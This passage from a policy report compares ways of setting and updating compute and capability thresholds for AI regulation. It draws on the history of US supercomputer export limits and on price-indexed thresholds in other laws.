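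Clusters of ordinary computers then raised the floor much further. In May 1999, an advisory committee told the Commerce Department that people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit of 28,000 MTOPS that President Clinton announced the following year. The 1998 study had listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, so judging by rated speed alone, a country could run all of them without importing any computer that needed a licence.

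In practice, clusters could only partly replace supercomputers. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis cited by GAO found that they reached at most about a third of the performance of the best parallel supercomputers, and engineers could not split some problems into parts for separate machines. Running a cluster was also harder than building one. But the laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security", and GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

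The government raised the limit to keep up with the market. It based the August 2000 increase on the processors that manufacturers expected to mass-produce within six months. The limit no longer had much effect. In explaining the 1999 increase, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, reported that national security agencies had found no definitive line between levels of computing power.

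### Waiting periods and reports to Congress

Congress made the limits harder to raise in November 1997, after companies had exported computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The 1998 defence authorization act, reproduced in *Title 50* of the US Code, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of the consulted departments objected within 10 days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check on every such computer after delivery.

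The new notice level was less than a third of the civilian limit and about a quarter of the floor that Goodman and colleagues had projected for 1997. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* cites an official's estimate that companies were exporting about two computers above the notice level a week. In the first reporting year, Tier 3 countries received 390, or more than seven a week, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999). Sales above a fixed threshold were growing, much as the number of AI models above a fixed compute threshold grows.

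To raise the notice level, the president must send Congress a report on whether other countries sell computers of the speed in question, what military uses those computers have, and how those uses would affect US security. Congress doesn't have to approve the new level, which originally took effect 180 days after the report. In October 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

The waiting period delayed only the notice level, and the president could raise the licence limit at once. In August 2000, Clinton reported to Congress that he was raising both to 28,000 MTOPS. The licence limit rose in October, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 until February 26, 2001, six months after the report. By then Clinton had already raised the licence limit again, to 85,000, and the notice level rose to match it 22 days later, on March 20.

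At the average growth rate of 1.9-fold a year, the limit needed to keep pace with the market rose by about 37 percent during a 180-day wait and by 11 percent during a 60-day one. The shorter wait did little harm, far less than the years in which nobody proposed an increase.

The required reports didn't give Congress the evidence it asked for. GAO (1999) found that the first did not fully meet the law's requirements. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses and left out their implications for US security. It mentioned clusters but not that they could already exceed the new limit. GAO also found that the January 2002 increase was not adequately justified. All of these increases went ahead because the law required a report and a waiting period but set no penalty for a poor report.

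GAO's criticism of the missing security analysis is convincing, but a better report might not have led to a lower limit. If a buyer could build a cluster that matched the computer for sale, officials would have had little reason to block the sale, however dangerous the computer's uses. From a proper analysis, Congress would mainly have learned what the country was giving up.

### The new unit

MTOPS also became a worse measure of performance. At a 1997 meeting, government and industry experts found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. By 2000, both groups considered the unit outdated because it did not account for how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory or how computers in a cluster exchanged data.

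In December 2005, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace their existing measure of computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) adopted the new measure, adjusted peak performance, the following April. It is the number of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second.

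President Bush set the new notice level at 0.75 weighted teraflops. A computer with ordinary processors reaches that level at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and one with vector processors at about 0.83 trillion. This makes the formula three times as strict for vector machines, the traditional supercomputers that Defense Department officials had considered the hardest to replace with clusters. The 2006 limit can't be compared exactly with the earlier ones, because two computers with the same MTOPS rating can have very different weighted ratings. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report behind this change also did not fully meet the 1998 act's requirements.

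### What carries over to training thresholds

Export officials could easily find out how fast a computer was. Manufacturers print a chip's speed on its data sheet, so anyone with the formula could work out a computer's rating before it was sold. The industry also told officials which processors it would release in the next few months. Training compute isn't published this way, so a regulator who wanted to set a compute threshold for AI would need developers to disclose it. But disclosure alone would not keep the threshold current, since the export limit did not change for three and a half years even though the data were easy to get.

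The export limit applied to each computer's speed, so a buyer could stay below it by linking many small ones. Clusters would not get around a training threshold this way, because it counts all the operations used to train a model, however many computers perform them. Distilling a large model into a small one is the closer parallel, because the large model's training doesn't count toward the small model's total.

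Wide availability forces export limits up, but it is not necessarily a reason to raise the threshold in a safety law. Refusing an export licence achieves nothing if the buyer can get an equally good computer elsewhere. But a duty to test a model or report incidents is still useful when ten other companies have similar models, because the government wants to know about problems with each of them. Availability matters more for rules meant to keep models away from foreign buyers, such as the US export rule on AI models of January 2025.

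The causes of erosion also differ. Goodman and colleagues noted that better software gradually reduces the computing a military task needs, but expected this to happen more slowly than hardware improved, and suggested that officials might not need to review these requirements as often. By the central estimates, AI training methods improve much faster than hardware, so the ceiling needs at least as much attention as the floor.

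Officials neglected the assessment of military uses more than any other part of the export reviews. The Defense Department agency responsible for those sections of the reports told GAO that it lacked the resources for its own review, so it relied on the 1998 study. To do its annual review well, California's Department of Technology would need staff who can work out how much training compute a dangerous capability currently takes, as well as how much the largest models use.

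## Thresholds that adjust by formula

US officials once left an export limit unchanged for three and a half years while computers got faster. A legislature can guard against this by writing a formula into the law, so that the threshold changes on a set date without a new decision. Formulas work well when they use an official statistic that everyone accepts, but the most relevant statistics for AI are secret or uncertain by large factors.

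### Where the formulas lead

The table assumes that a law starts in late 2023 with a threshold of either 10^26 FLOP or $100 million, when $100 million buys exactly 10^26 FLOP. It also assumes 3 percent annual inflation and the central rate of improvement in price-performance, a factor of 1.35 a year.

| Formula | Late 2026 | Late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, adjusted for consumer prices | $109 million (buys 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP) | $123 million (buys 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP) |
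| $100 million, adjusted for the price of computing | $41 million (buys 10^26 FLOP) | $12 million (buys 10^26 FLOP) |
| 10^26 divided by a twofold annual efficiency gain | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| 10^26 divided by a threefold gain | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10^26 divided by a sixfold gain | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Twice the largest known training run | 2 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^29 |

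The last row starts with the largest training run of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold was then twice that record. The 2026 figure uses the reported total of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. For 2030, the low end assumes the record doubles every two years, and the high end assumes it quadruples every year.

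Within three years, the highest threshold in the table is more than 4,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from whether a threshold tracks a fixed level of capability or the frontier.

### Indexing to prices

Consumer price indexes are public, official and very hard for an AI company to influence. Tying a training-cost threshold to one, as SB 1047's inflation clause would have done, moves the threshold in the wrong direction, because consumer prices usually rise while training gets cheaper. The indexes suit thresholds based on a company's size, and other laws show what happens to those thresholds with and without indexing.

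Since 1972, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, a threshold that was never indexed to inflation. Prices have risen almost eightfold since then, so a threshold with the same purchasing power would be above $75,000. Banks file about 20 million of these reports a year. The $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 is not indexed either, though at 3 percent inflation it would take decades to erode as much.

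California's privacy law covers businesses above a revenue threshold that the Legislature set at $25 million in 2018 and tied to consumer prices. The first adjustment, in January 2025, raised the threshold by 6.5 percent to $26.625 million, although prices had risen by roughly a quarter since 2018. Drafters who index a threshold therefore still need to choose the base date and adjustment schedule with some care.

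The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the government before large mergers, uses a different index. Its original threshold of $15 million stood from 1976 until 2000, when Congress raised it to $50 million and tied it to gross national product. The threshold had reached $126.4 million by 2025, whereas indexing to consumer prices would have brought it to only about $85 million. Indexing to gross national product keeps the threshold constant relative to the size of the economy, much as defining a compute threshold as a fraction of the largest training run would keep it constant relative to the frontier.

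A compute price index would multiply the cost threshold by p(t) / p(0), the ratio of the current price of one operation to its initial price. If the index is accurate, the threshold always equals the cost of 10^26 operations, so a run exceeds it exactly when it uses more than 10^26 operations. The formula is therefore equivalent to a fixed compute threshold with measurement error added.

That error could be large. Indexed to the one-year H100 contract prices reported earlier, a threshold of $100 million in the second half of 2023 would have fallen to $57 million by October 2025 and risen to $81 million by April 2026. Indexed to B200 spot prices, it would have more than doubled in six weeks of spring 2026. A twelve-month average would smooth out most of these swings but lag the market by about six months. A legislature that wants the threshold to represent a fixed amount of compute should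 set it in operations.

### Dividing by algorithmic efficiency

A law could set its threshold at F / A(t) to keep covering models of the same capability. Barnett argues that a compute threshold has to come down this way once developers can train dangerous models below it. But estimates of A(t) come from research papers that disagree, and the gap between them compounds each year. At the high estimate, where A(t) grows twentyfold a year, the threshold in late 2026 would be 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousand times lower than at the low estimate of twofold a year.

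Researchers also revise their estimates. If the body that publishes the index used a threefold annual rate for three years and then decided that the correct rate was sixfold, the threshold would drop eightfold at once. The law could apply the new threshold only to future runs, but models trained in the meantime would have escaped the rules because of the error.

Developers would also have some influence over the index, which depends on knowing how much compute recent models took to train. A company that wanted a higher threshold could withhold the figures for its most efficient models, and the index would then understate progress.

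At the central rate, the formula eventually makes the threshold absurdly low. A training run at the 2030 threshold of 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP would take one H100 about ten and a half days at 40 percent utilization and cost roughly $700 at October 2026 rents. Sixfold progress will probably not last that long, and many training methods save less on small runs, so a model trained at that threshold would be much weaker than the 10^26 FLOP model of 2023. A floor of, for example, 10^24 FLOP would keep the threshold from falling that far, but the threshold would be fixed again once it reached the floor.

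### Following the largest training run

Besides their forecasts for fixed thresholds, Kumar and Manning predicted how many models would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth.

A regulator could plan its staffing around 14 to 16 models a year. That count is stable partly because Kumar and Manning assume that the relative sizes of models will follow the same pattern as in past years. Epoch AI let the pattern vary, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 such models. The historical trend is weak, so a regulator should take the wider range seriously.

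The size of the largest training run is also secret or, at best, rumoured. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP based on the Grok 4 figure and 10^26 FLOP based on the GPT-6 Astra figure. Epoch AI looks for large models in recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, none of which would reveal a model that a company uses only internally.

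An agency could require developers to report their training compute in confidence. But if it then published a threshold set at a tenth of the record, anyone could multiply by ten to learn the record holder's total. Laboratories usually keep that number from competitors, as IT之家 notes. The agency could hide most of the detail, with little loss of accuracy, by rounding the threshold to the nearest factor of three.

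It is unlikely that anyone would train a larger model just to raise the threshold. If the threshold is a tenth of the record training run, and the record is 10^27 FLOP, doubling the threshold would take a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost nearly $4 billion on H100s at October 2026 rents. Overstating a run's compute costs nothing, so the rule would need penalties for false reports.

The more serious problem is that this formula favours efficient developers. A threshold of a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's reported compute would be 10^26, which would exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A company that trains wastefully raises the threshold for competitors that reach the same capability with less compute.

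With a multiple above one, a model can lose coverage by setting a new record. If the threshold is twice the largest run, a model that uses more than twice the previous record's compute is covered while it trains. Once the record is updated, the threshold becomes twice that model's own total, and the model is no longer covered. To prevent this, the law would have to decide coverage at the start of training and keep it fixed.

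A law could also cover the ten models with the most training compute, or the five developers with the largest runs. This keeps the workload constant by definition, although the risk varies. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario for 2030, a top-ten rule would cover the 3 models near the frontier and 7 much smaller ones. In the aggressive scenario, it would leave out 46 models within a factor of ten of the largest. Unless the law counted close variants of a model together, a company could also use them to fill several of the ten places and push competitors' models off the list.

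### The best open-weight model as a reference

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced AI models. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. It exempted any model less powerful than the best one whose weights anyone could download, so the effective threshold would rise as better open-weight models came out. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply.

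Comparing a model with open ones makes sense for an export control, which achieves little once foreign buyers can download something better. The telecommunications agency NTIA used the same comparison when it recommended audits, especially for closed models that are more capable than the advanced open ones. Those closed models indicate what open models will be able to do later.

The result depends on what "powerful" means. If it means training compute, the reference may never have moved. Llama 3.1-405B, a very large open model from Meta, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Stanford HAI described two later Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, as the most powerful open-weight models yet, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model, but not the tokens its developer trained it on. Large models also often use only some of their parameters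 for each token. If Kimi K3 was trained on 40 trillion tokens, a figure invented for illustration, it would have taken 2.4 × 10^25 operations using 100 billion parameters per token, which is below the American threshold, or 6.7 × 10^26 using all of them, which is above it.

If "powerful" means capable, the reference moves quickly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A new frontier model would therefore leave the rule's scope after about half a year. A safety law that required a risk report every six months would produce one report on each model, perhaps two.

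Companies could also manipulate this reference openly and legally. A developer that released the weights of a strong model would exempt every weaker closed model from regulation, including its own and its competitors'. Under an American law, a Chinese lab could trigger the same exemption unintentionally.

### Which models and developers each formula would cover

The table names only some of the covered models because little public data is available for 2026. The last row shows a mixed rule that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, discussed below.

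| Rule | Covered in late 2026 | Covered in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^26, or a cost threshold tied to computing prices | GPT-6 Astra, Grok 3 and Grok 4; probably Anthropic's largest models | 61 to 528 models in total, in Epoch AI's scenarios |
| Cost threshold tied to consumer prices | GPT-6 Astra, Grok 3 and Grok 4; possibly Anthropic's largest models | Fewer than under a fixed 10^26 |
| Division by threefold efficiency | All 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, plus Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B; at least 13 developers | Any developer with about $90,000 for computing |
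| Division by sixfold efficiency | Also DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B; at least 14 developers, and probably many more | Anyone with one H100 and two weeks |
| Twice the largest known run | No known model | Only runs that double the record |
| A tenth of the largest known run | The same models as a fixed 10^26, if GPT-6 Astra holds the record | 3 to 56 models near the frontier |
| Ten largest models | At most ten developers, including OpenAI and xAI | At most ten developers |
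| More capable than the best open model | Closed models with a lead over open ones, typically from the past half year | Unknown, and none if open models take the lead |
| 10^25 plus a test of company size | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta | Large AI companies |

Whether DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the adjusted threshold depends on the efficiency rate used. Training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula, which is just under the threshold at the threefold rate but seven times the threshold at the sixfold rate.

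### What a developer can know before training

A company planning a training run needs to know whether the law will cover the resulting model. If the threshold fell continuously at the sixfold rate, it would drop by 36 percent during a three-month run. A run planned at 30 percent below the threshold would be above it by the end.

A threshold tied to the largest training run rises when a competitor sets a new record, so a developer who planned to stay below it still will. Dividing a threshold by an efficiency index lowers it as training becomes more efficient, which can unexpectedly bring developers under the rule. Under a top-ten rule, developers can't be sure they are covered until their competitors' runs have finished, so it is hard to impose duties that apply during training.

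Lawmakers can solve most of this by publishing each year's threshold in advance and applying the one in force when training starts. The merger rules are similar but apply the threshold in force when the deal closes, which works because most deals close within months. However, at the central rate, a threshold published a year ahead is out of date by a factor of six by the time it takes effect.

Tying a threshold to a privately run index also raises a constitutional question. If a statute set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run in Epoch AI's database, the staff of a private research group would decide which companies the law covers each time they corrected an entry. The US Supreme Court held in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) that Congress can't give private parties regulatory power over an industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which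 a private company calculates the figures behind a charge, because the company only advises the government agency that makes the decision. European law has limited the transfer of discretionary powers to outside bodies since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958.

A statute that relies on private data would be safer if an agency examined the data and adopted the number itself. The consumer price index doesn't need this step because a government bureau produces it. The same bureau already adjusts processor prices for quality, so it could plausibly produce a price index for AI computing. But no government publishes a data series on algorithmic efficiency or the largest training runs.

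### Mixed designs

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) combines a low compute threshold with a test of company size. Its duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and an agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

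A company can meet the size test through either AI revenue or spending on AI research, so the test covers a company that spends billions and sells nothing, which California's law misses. Because only revenue from AI counts, a retailer that trains one large model is excluded unless it also spends $1 billion on AI research. The size test also resolves most of David Sacks's objection to the 10^25 figure.

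The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names the companies listed in the last row of the table. That list looks too short, since Epoch AI credits Nvidia with a model above 10^25 and Nvidia almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Its chip sales might also count as "AI-derived revenue". ByteDance and Huawei may qualify too, if the law reaches foreign developers. Like any size test, this one misses small companies. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train.

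A legislature could instead write a schedule of automatic changes and let an agency suspend them. The threshold might halve every January unless the agency suspends that year's change and publishes its reasons. A threshold of 10^26 in late 2023 would then fall to 1.3 × 10^25 three years later. At the central rate of efficiency growth, the effective compute of a model just below the threshold would rise 27-fold over those years, compared with 216-fold under a fixed threshold. The schedule has no secret inputs because it needs no index, and developers can see the scheduled thresholds years ahead.

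The rate of halving would be a cautious guess. The main advantage of a schedule is that the threshold would fall even if the agency did nothing. The European Commission has never had to explain why its threshold hasn't changed. Under a schedule, an agency that wanted to keep the old number would have to defend it in public. Companies would probably lobby for a suspension every year, so the law should limit how long each one lasts.

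An expiry date puts more pressure on the legislature. If the threshold lapses after three years, legislators have to review it or lose the rule, and they may well lose it. The US Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001 when Congress didn't renew it, and presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls going until a new law passed in 2018. A better design would have a stricter threshold take effect on the expiry date, because the companies with the most influence would then want legislators to act.

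### Measuring capability instead

All these formulas try to correct for the loose connection between compute and what a model can do. A law could instead refer to capability directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. It points out that under a compute threshold, two models with identical capabilities can face different rules. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made a similar argument in December, according to IT之家, and added that regulators should consider how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

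A capability threshold would have large advantages over any compute formula. It would not erode when training methods improve, and it would apply to distilled models and models whose skill came from reinforcement learning based on what they can do.

Someone would still have to turn capability into a number. The scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks could rank models even as individual benchmarks go out of date. But its scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its capability index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that interval covers about six months of progress. If a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether it covered this model. A general score is also a poor measure of a particular danger, such as skill with pathogens, so a legal trigger would need tests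 for each kind of risk.

A developer could lower its model's score by testing it carelessly or giving it too little time to reason. Outside evaluators would help, but they are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed framework for specifying its override of state law in far more detail than its measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors. It finds that policymakers would have to build most of what is missing.

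The most important objection is that test results arrive after training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that once it exists, a government may be unable to verify that every copy is gone. If the duty to guard a model against theft began only when it failed a test, it could already have been stolen.

Developers know something about a model's capability before they train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Kaplan says that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a commentator who considers it much better than compute alone because it reflects gains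 in efficiency. A law could therefore require developers to forecast a model's loss before a large run. But only the developer could make the forecast, outsiders couldn't check it until the run ended, and it would miss any capability that reinforcement learning added later.

One law can use both compute and test results, as in the first-filter design that Heim and Koessler proposed. It would use compute to trigger the duties that have to start early, and test results to determine which restrictions follow.

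The law needs a second way to cover capable models that fall below the threshold. It could require any large AI company to test every model that scores close to the company's best, regardless of training compute. Anthropic's smaller models would then be tested because Anthropic is a covered company, but a capable model from an unknown start-up would still go untested until somebody noticed it.
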